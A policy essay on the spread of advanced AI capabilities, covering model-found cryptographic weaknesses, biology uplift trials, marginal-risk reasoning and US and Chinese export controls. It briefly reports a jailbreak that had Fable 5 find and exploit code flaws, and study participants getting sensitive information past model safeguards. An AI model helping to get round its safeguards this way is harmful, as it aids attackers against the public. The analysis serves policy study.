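Time matters more than usual because upgrading encryption later doesn't protect messages already sent. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock once the breakthroughs matured (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). According to VandeHei, the companies and the government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. An organization that could have started upgrading in August but waited until December will have sent several more months of messages that someone may one day read.

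*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) favors careful disclosure, so that people have time to respond before the details come out, but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer and co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, argues that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. A pause would leave American defenders ignorant of weaknesses that a rival might still find. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other, which supports her argument, though they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses.

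Anthropic and OpenAI quote her argument with approval, but they are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards are sensible protection against criminals, but they also keep independent cryptographers from using the best tools to test the same methods. The NSA's proposed first look raises a different problem, because an agency that breaks codes might prefer that some weaknesses stay unrepaired.

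These weaknesses are unlikely to stay secret for many years. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months from the closed model's release. The models that found these weaknesses are not yet on sale, so defenders may have somewhat longer than that, unless someone steals the findings or a rival developer is further ahead than it appears. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but most hospitals and local governments have far fewer engineers to do the same work.

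## Whether wider access lets small groups do mass harm

A few people with a good model and some computers can do serious damage to networks. Killing thousands of people usually takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well, and terrorist groups, cartels and lone attackers have rarely had all three. A capable model could supply some of what they lack.

### Attempts, success and severity

Risk analysts often multiply three factors:

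expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The expected harm from catastrophic attacks is the attempt rate (how often people try to carry one out) times the success rate (the share of attempts that work) times the severity (the harm a successful attack does). If ten groups try in a decade, each with a 1% chance of success, and a success would kill 100,000 people, the expected toll for the decade is 10,000 deaths.

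If wider access brought in ten more groups as able as the first ten, the expected toll would double. But people who try only because a model helps them are probably less able than those who would have tried anyway. If each new group has a 0.1% chance of success, the expected toll rises from 10,000 to 11,000. Raising the original groups' chance from 1% to 2% would add ten times as much. Unless a model makes beginners competent, its help to a few capable people matters more than the number of beginners it encourages.

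The severity of an attack depends mostly on the weapon. Better advice won't let someone with a knife cause a catastrophe, but a contagious disease spreads without further effort from the attacker. This is why so much of the research on AI and mass harm is about biology.

### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with tools already available. Researchers usually measure it by giving some people a model and others only internet access. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two trials from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, and neither showed a significant difference. In a later Anthropic trial, the uplift was 2.53-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with Sonnet 4.

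Some of these early trials had only eight to ten participants. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 novices for eight sets of computer-based tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who could program, each worked either with models or without them throughout.

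Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63–6.87). They also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices weren't drawing on the models' full abilities. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

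Laboratory work produced a very different result. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the five tasks, which together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence but involved only a harmless virus.

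The main test was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% to 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a typical uplift of about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

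This null result doesn't rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models it tested are also old now. One of the trial's senior researchers, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), observes that studies this thorough often don't fit into companies' release schedules. By early 2026, anyone could download Kimi K2.5, which was about as capable overall as GPT-5, one of the newest models in the trial.

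Bad advice explains part of the failure. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task that required planning at a computer before laboratory work. By the original count, 56 people with models had planned correctly, and only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded. But only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part was up to 41%. The other participants might have failed at the bench even with a workable plan. However, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

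### What the companies conclude about their own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

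In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR criticizes the company for relying on tests that need a lot of human labor. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May.

OpenAI's "High" rating covers models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI gave GPT-5 this rating as a precaution, acknowledging it had no definitive evidence that the model could provide such help. OpenAI later treated all three GPT-5.6 models the same way.

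These ratings are compatible with the laboratory trial, because they mostly concern newer models and the companies apply them when serious help is plausible, without waiting for proof. Anthropic's concern about well-resourced attackers may be the more important finding, because capable groups add most to expected harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting.

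### Knowledge, skill and materials

Skeptics of biological uplift often point to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, respond that the term covers both routine laboratory techniques, which beginners can learn in days or weeks, and the judgment to solve an unfamiliar problem, which takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022 alone. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the routine skills, so inexperience offers little protection against them.

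The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices using only the internet learned to grow cells, which was better than the researchers had expected. But only nine of the 153 participants finished the three central tasks, and the trial gave participants a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

If so many people already have the basic skills and hardly any of them attack, a lack of willing attackers has probably protected the public more than a lack of skill has. Wider access is most dangerous when it reaches the few groups that are willing to attack but lack the skill. Terrorists and lone attackers have repeatedly attempted biological attacks, with limited success because the work is so complex, according to an assessment quoted in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026).

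### A fast attack and a slow defense

Amodei and Hendrycks et al. worry about biology partly because an attack could spread in weeks, while a vaccine takes much longer to develop, produce and give to people. They are right about this gap once a new disease is spreading. Nobody can deliver a vaccine to everyone at once the way a software company can send out a patch.

Before that, the attacker may also be slow, and defenders can act. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check what customers order and who they are. Other physical checks can cover equipment and laboratory access. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes an analysis that proposes nine layers of defense. Cutting off information and materials might stop a lone attacker but mostly wouldn't stop a state, which would have to be deterred.

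The three-factor model gives a rough idea of how effective such checks would need to be. If AI models multiply the success rate by m, and a check stops a share c of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the new success rate is m × (1 − c) times the old one. The check cancels the increase when c = 1 − 1/m.

| Source of the uplift figure | Uplift (m) | Share a check must stop to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
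| Laboratory trial, pooled estimate | 1.42 | 30% |
| Laboratory trial, upper end of the range | 2.62 | 62% |
| Computer-based tasks | 4.16 | 76% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because answering questions correctly is much easier than carrying out an attack. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. A check that stopped half of the attacks would offset that doubling. All these calculations assume that the model doesn't also help the attacker get past the check.

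Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, finds weaknesses in DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research. She was writing about five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. The company blocked them, though no law required it to. The cases don't prove that anyone was building a weapon, but they involved trained people, whom a check designed for novices might not stop. Quite a few scientists nevertheless think current safeguards are sufficient, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition.

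Screening orders for known dangers works best when the weapon is already known, so it protects well against the novice in CB-1 but less well against the expert team in CB-2.

### Cartel drones and the spread of skill

In an August 2026 paper, Kempkey and colleagues asked whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside the great powers could make catastrophes more likely as AI improves. For terrorism, they traced three routes from such conflicts to mass harm and used published research and historical cases to judge how each would affect the three factors. They gave their judgments on a scale that British intelligence analysts use, in which "unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%.

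| Route | More attempts (now / later) | More success (now / later) | Greater severity (now / later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills learned in war zones | Unlikely / unlikely | Likely / highly likely | Unlikely / realistic possibility |
| Planning attacks with AI | Realistic possibility / likely | Realistic possibility / likely | Unlikely / realistic possibility |
| Coordinating groups with AI | Unlikely / realistic possibility | Unlikely / realistic possibility | Unlikely / realistic possibility |

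Kempkey and colleagues have moderate confidence in their judgments in the first two rows and low confidence in the third. The judgments cover only whether a factor will rise, so even a "highly likely" increase could be tiny. They also depend on armed groups getting capable AI, and the researchers don't try to predict when that will happen.

Cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022, and 260 in the first half of 2023. In 2025, Ukrainian investigators were reportedly looking into whether people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn how to fly attack drones. The surge in Mexico came before those reports, so it can't be a result of that training.

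Kempkey and colleagues stress that the spread so far has been of human skill, not AI. The figures show how quickly criminals can take up a cheap commercial technology once a few of them know how to use it, but not that access to language models contributed. A downloaded model can't fully replace the experience of a fighter who has flown drones under fire and knows how to handle jamming and equipment failure.

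AI may later spread by the same route. By 2025, some Ukrainian units were using software that lets one operator choose a target while several drones coordinate the strike. A veteran could take knowledge of this software to an armed group at home. That would worry Kempkey and colleagues more than the current transfers, because one person could then control a much larger attack.

### Planning an attack with a chatbot

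Written instructions for attacks existed long before AI, and decades of freely available bomb manuals didn't lead to a surge of sophisticated bombings. But a manual can't answer questions, and an experienced accomplice who can might be an informant. Kempkey and colleagues think a chatbot could combine the accomplice's flexibility with the secrecy of working alone.

That secrecy depends on whether the model is open or closed. The developer of a closed model can read a plotter's conversations and may alert the police, so the plotter risks exposure. Pan and Cheng argue in *Unleashing AI for Peace* (2025) that running a model on local hardware removes this chance of detection. An open model may therefore be safer for an attacker to use, even if its advice is no better than a closed model's.

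Attackers have already used AI for planning. Kempkey and colleagues list several cases from 2025, including a clinic bombing in Palm Springs and a Tesla Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas. They found little evidence that AI made these attacks more effective than older methods would have. European police figures for 2024 also show conventional methods: 22 arson attacks, 11 bombings, 8 stabbings and 6 shootings.

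AI agents could change this, because they can carry out parts of a plan instead of just describing it. In laboratories, they have designed chemistry experiments and run them on robotic equipment. But they can't yet get past the screening of chemical purchases or place a device in a guarded building. Kempkey and colleagues consider agents least developed at the stage of using a weapon. For now, AI planning is more likely to lead to a few additional ordinary attacks than to a catastrophic one.

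### Harm beyond existing tools

Many developers judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do with existing tools. Information that anyone can find in a library therefore doesn't count against a model. The assessment depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares an open-weight model's answers about homemade weapons with information on the web. The developers removed the model's refusals before testing it, and left out biological and nuclear weapons because these need specialized equipment or materials. They judged the model safe to release, partly because its answers added nothing to what was already online.

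A developer could instead compare its model with the best open model that people can already download. A model that would greatly help an attacker could then count as adding nothing, if the open model would help just as much.

Comparing each release with the best model already available can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If ten releases in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous one, every developer can say that its own release adds little, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6. Once one developer releases a model with a dangerous ability, every later release also looks safer, because it is compared with a model that already has that ability.

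Critics of judging models by their marginal risk are right that total risk can grow this way, but comparing every new model with the web ignores the models people already have. If Kimi K3 is already on an attacker's computer, withholding a similar model does nothing to stop that attacker. The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A single developer can change only what its own release adds, while governments that could set a rule for all developers should ask what would be available if everyone followed it.

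The risk also depends on how easy a model is to run. Few small groups can run Kimi K3 on their own hardware, so a model with the same abilities that ran on one ordinary computer would add real risk.

### What Washington and Beijing could do together

The United States and China have the most influence over which models exist, and neither wants terrorists to have a biological weapon. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security between the two countries since 2019. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by participants, proposes three kinds of cooperation:

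- Both countries could adopt common safety guidelines for models, so that attackers can't simply switch to the country with weaker rules.
- They could share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including what they asked for and how they behaved.
- They could set up a hotline for emergencies, for instance if a terrorist group disguised an attack to look as if the other government had launched it.

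Michael O'Hanlon, another American participant, supports these ideas but doubts they will be enough while the two powers prepare to fight each other. He also thinks AI and biology are harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, because computers and biological laboratories are much less conspicuous than nuclear facilities.

The Chinese participants agree that cooperation is possible. Qi Haotian wants to start with small, specific projects, such as similar safeguards for AI answers about chemistry and biology, and build trust through practice. He opposes broad limits on the spread of AI, which could hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng thinks an agreement between two countries can't contain a technology that is so easy to copy. He wants the two countries to revive the official talks they began in Geneva in May 2024, agree on a few uses of AI that both consider unacceptable, and take these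 to the United Nations.

Pan and Cheng point out that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already obliges every state to have effective laws against terrorists and other non-state actors acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They want governments to confirm that this duty covers AI. They also propose taxing models according to how much they could contribute to such weapons, with credits for developers that help prevent the weapons' spread. The tax would make developers pay for some of the risk they create, but it requires a measure of that risk, which the uplift trials can't yet provide.

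Chan's first two proposals would work much better for closed models than for open ones, because developers of open models can't enforce safeguards or see misuse. Since the strongest open models are Chinese, a joint test for dangerous biological abilities before publication would probably do more to prevent mass harm by small groups than shared rules for chatbots. Qi's objection to broad limits doesn't necessarily rule out such a narrow test, but China would have to be willing to hold back a model that failed.

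## What governments have done to limit the spread, and at what cost

A joint test before publication would work only if both governments could stop a developer from publishing a model that failed. The United States has no rule that allows this, and China has only a draft. Both have mostly tried to limit other routes by which AI capabilities spread. The table lists the main control on each route as of early December 2026.

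| Route | Main control | What it can stop | What gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to closed models | An American export license, which the government required for two models in June 2026 and dropped within three weeks; developers' own bans on some countries | Use by ordinary foreign customers | Resellers with false accounts; similar models from other developers |
| Published weights | None in the United States; draft controls in China, with registration in the meantime | New releases from the country that sets the rule | Copies people already have; releases from other countries |
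| Distillation | Developers' terms of use and account bans | Large campaigns that the developer recognizes | New accounts; answers already collected |
| Sale of chips | American export licenses since October 2022 | Large, open purchases | Smuggling; Chinese chips; more efficient training |
| Rental of chips | An American license rule of November 2026 | Large data centers that serve Chinese companies | Smaller amounts from unconnected data centers |

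### The 2025 rule and published weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which capped chip exports to some countries and required a license to send the weights of advanced closed models abroad. Cheung and Wang (2026) note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the framework did not restrict published weights. The Commerce Department's reason, quoted by Gomes, was that the economic and social benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks".

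The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open one. This made some sense, because withholding a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But the rule on weights would have loosened as capabilities spread, because each stronger open model, even one published in China, would have removed additional closed models from the American government's control.

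The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and later formally withdrew the control on weights. Cheung and Wang conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights. That may be too strong for weights that a developer still keeps private. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says access to weights is probably a "release" of technology, which existing export law can cover. Once a developer has published the weights, it is too late to control them this way. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints.

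An order not to publish weights would also raise a free speech question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so a court might see them more as a machine than as a text. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unclear but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. When American officials license speech, courts expect clear standards, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. These requirements would be useful even if weights aren't speech, because they prevent an official from blocking a release by not answering.

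### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government review their most capable models for cyber risks up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement.

Ten days later, on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department with a binding order to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

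Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter didn't explain the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The evidence seemed to concern a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in which someone asked Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that nearly all new releases would stop if every developer had to recall models for this reason.

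*The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, adds that in one case the model had also shown how to exploit a flaw. That makes the finding more serious than Anthropic's account suggests, though it doesn't show that Fable 5 could do anything other models couldn't.

The government had lifted the controls by July 1, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned gradually, with a new safety filter that a Commerce Department laboratory had tested. Mythos 5 went to American organizations first. The withdrawal's clearest benefit is the better filter. For 18 days, neither foreign attackers nor American defenders could use the two models, while rival models that could find the same flaws stayed on sale.

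### Whether using a model exports it

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review doubts that the law allowed this. The section that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a set list of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country and didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models had.

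The larger problem is what counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

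The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to recovering source code from compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes do this, but the rules expressly exclude compiled software from deemed exports. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. That might cover instructions for building a weapon part, but the June letter restricted the models as a whole.

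In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This explains the law's purpose well, but a judge would probably start with its wording, where the government's position is weaker.

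The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing in part that the models are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from controls under a separate law on emergency economic powers. Because the government lifted the directive about a week later, the courts may never rule on it, and other developers still can't be sure whether Commerce could impose a similar directive on them.

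### A license without published rules

The government was supposed to have a framework for its early reviews by August 1. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not published it. Outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) shows that little had changed by early November.

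The framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models, but nobody can check this without the text. Developers of closed models can withdraw a model when something goes wrong, yet if the exemption exists, they face a review that developers of open models avoid.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows how the system has worked. Steptoe reports that the company first offered the model's flagship version to about 20 organizations that the White House had approved. The list was secret, and other organizations had no way to apply. OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default."

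A developer that has seen Commerce take a competitor's product off the market in one evening will find it hard to refuse a voluntary review. Officials could use this power to reward friendly companies and punish critics, and without published standards nobody could tell. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, was unsure whether the June directive came from hostility to Anthropic or from extreme caution about national security. Anthropic had already clashed with the government over the company's usage policy. Secrecy also hurts officials who act in good faith, because they can't show that they treated every company alike.

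Some secrecy is necessary, since a full description of a jailbreak would help attackers, but that doesn't justify hiding which models need approval, how quickly officials must decide, or how a company can appeal. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* accepts that governments may regulate AI companies, and asks for a more transparent process. Anthropic similarly wants the government to have a legal power to block unsafe releases under clear rules. Passing legislation would take longer than sending a letter, so the government might still need a temporary emergency power, perhaps one that expires unless a court renews it.

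### Customers abroad

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that foreign governments and businesses learned from the June withdrawal not to depend on American AI. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the withdrawal, under a license that lets anyone download and run it. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls."

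Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to the American measure. The advertising may well have been a response, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes more than a day to train, so the models must have been in preparation long before.

Graylin and Rosenwasser's figures on the popularity of Chinese models have a similar problem. On OpenRouter, Chinese open models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. They published this less than three weeks after the directive, so nearly all of the growth must have come before it. OpenRouter also handles only a small part of the market. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that Singapore had based a model for its national AI program on Qwen by January 2026. Price is probably a more important reason for the growth than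 the directive. According to R Street, GLM-5.2 costs about a fifth as much as leading American models.

The directive could still have influenced undecided customers. Speaking at the Center for a New American Security, Saif Khan predicted that much of the world will prefer Chinese open models, "at least on the margin" (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). Palantir, an American defense contractor, also advised customers around the world to use open models so that they could control their own fate.

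Control over access is a source of American influence. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that cheap Chinese models reduce the United States' leverage as a supplier. Even large American companies use these models, because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to another company. Threatening to withdraw a model is less effective when the customer has an alternative, and each time Washington carries out such a threat, it gives more customers a reason to look for one.

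China could gain some of the influence that the United States loses. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too. An essay in Lawfare compares the models to the subsidized equipment that Chinese companies supplied for foreign telephone networks, which left Ethiopia dependent on Chinese suppliers for years. The comparison is only partly right because a country can keep running a model it has downloaded. The country would still depend on China for better versions, and perhaps for chips and support.

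Graylin and Rosenwasser also warn that a ban on foreign nationals would lock engineers at American AI companies out of their own best models, but they overstate how many. They say most would be locked out, because up to 70% of the technical staff at leading developers were born abroad. The directive didn't cover citizens or lawful residents, though, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other. Losing even a minority of its researchers would still seriously harm a developer's work, including its work on safety.

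### Proposals to ban Chinese models

In July 2026, some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Cheung and Wang write that a proposal to label models by country of origin was also under discussion. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that the largest American technology companies resisted broad restrictions.

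The government could enforce a ban against banks and cloud companies, which keep records and want to avoid fines. It couldn't do much about a criminal who downloads the same model from a foreign website. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, likewise sees little use in such bans.

A better reason for a ban is that a Chinese model might contain hidden weaknesses that put American users at risk. That danger comes from where the model was made, not from how many people have it. The government could deal with much of it by testing models and limiting their use in sensitive systems.

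### Chips and rented computing power

Controls on chips are more likely to last, because nobody can copy a chip for free. In April 2026, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, told Congress that supplying China with advanced AI chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reports that he wanted to keep the controls and close their loopholes.

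American policy hasn't been very consistent. Lohn notes that the government loosened its chip controls in late 2025, and it later allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In April 2026, a House committee advanced several bills on export controls. At the same time, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stayed in authorized places. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that Congress was still weighing stricter controls for its annual defense bill in early December.

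The rule on rented chips took effect on November 19. Its limit of 12 million units of processing performance equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly 15,800 units each. Running at 40% of their rated speed, these chips would take about seven months to do the calculations that Epoch AI estimates went into Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to run or adapt a model, but it needs a licensed supplier, several unconnected suppliers, or chips in China to train a large one quickly.

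It is too early to measure the effect, but Moonshot reportedly expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it lost its overseas computing power. A developer's newest model is, on average, half as old as the time between releases, so moving from six-month to yearly releases would raise its average age from about three months to six. If each release came as close to the frontier as before, Moonshot's newest model would be about three months further behind on average. The best available open model would fall behind by less, because other companies publish in between. Even so, an extra month or two would help defenders who can patch within weeks.

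Other evidence suggests that chip controls slow Chinese developers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese rivals are finding workarounds. Cheung and Wang cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told investors in May that the shortage of computing power put China two years behind. He had a reason to stress the shortage, since investors could pay for more chips. Money also explains part of the gap. In 2025, the four biggest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, compared with less than $40 billion for their Chinese equivalents. The controls may account for some of that difference, because Chinese companies can't spend money on chips that nobody is allowed to sell them.

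Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls. So the controls didn't preserve the American lead, though the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

The H200 case raises a more serious objection. After Washington allowed some sales, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying the chip because it wanted them to buy from Chinese manufacturers, even though the H200 was better than the Chinese chips they could get. The Chinese government is apparently willing to slow its developers for a while in exchange for a stronger chip industry. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter American controls strengthen the incentives behind China's AI effort by making scarce resources matter more. If so, the controls gain time now but lose some of their effect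 later. But Chinese developers have kept renting Nvidia chips abroad, so Chinese chips evidently don't yet meet their needs.

Chip controls may also encourage the publication of model weights. According to Cheung and Wang, the Chinese government supports open models partly because it is short of computing power. Developers around the world improve the models at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them. Controls meant to hold back the Chinese army could therefore lead to more free models, which criminals can also download.

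Chinese companies have reasons besides the chip shortage to publish their models. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said that the success of DeepSeek's R1 had persuaded Z.ai that openness could make it famous and still bring in revenue. Americans also wouldn't trust an online service from a Chinese company. But ByteDance, which is also Chinese, keeps its Doubao models closed. So chip controls may make publication more attractive, but a company's business plan probably matters more.

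### China's draft controls

The Chinese government also has doubts about releasing models openly. In July, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but, in the same speech, called for early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI secure. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. According to Cheung and Wang, officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offense under the National Security Law.

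On October 16, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Beijing updates this list from time to time, and added battery technologies in July 2025 (CSET, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*). The October draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). Other prohibited exports would include the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defense (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

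The draft treats different ways of supplying a model differently, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) sets out:

- Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services.
- Installing a restricted model on servers abroad could require permission, though a Chinese company that used its own cloud there would get easier treatment.
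- Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports could qualify for automatic licenses.

This is almost the reverse of what Washington did in June. The American directive cut off an online service, which the developer could monitor and switch off, while the United States did not restrict published weights. The Chinese draft leaves online services alone and concentrates on transfers that the developer can't undo. The Chinese distinction is better for limiting the spread of a dangerous ability, but automatic licenses could make the control on open models mostly a formality.

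Since the day the draft appeared, exporters have had to register the transfers it covers. An account linked to Chinese state television announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until November 15, and the ministries don't appear to have issued a final version since.

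CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, presents the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights. Events since then suggest that any shift will be gradual. In early November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in British tests of network attacks. Either the restriction on technology for finding flaws isn't meant for general models, or officials were willing to allow this release. Moonshot weakened the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing it, but it isn't known whether the draft influenced that decision.

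Chinese scholars have proposed where to draw a stricter limit. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposes that developers only register ordinary open models, while frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed. Huang Li would forbid publishing the weights of any model that could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement to impose a similar ban. Both proposals depend on reliable tests for dangerous abilities. CNAS warns that without such tests, officials will misjudge some models, and a dangerous one that passes will spread worldwide.

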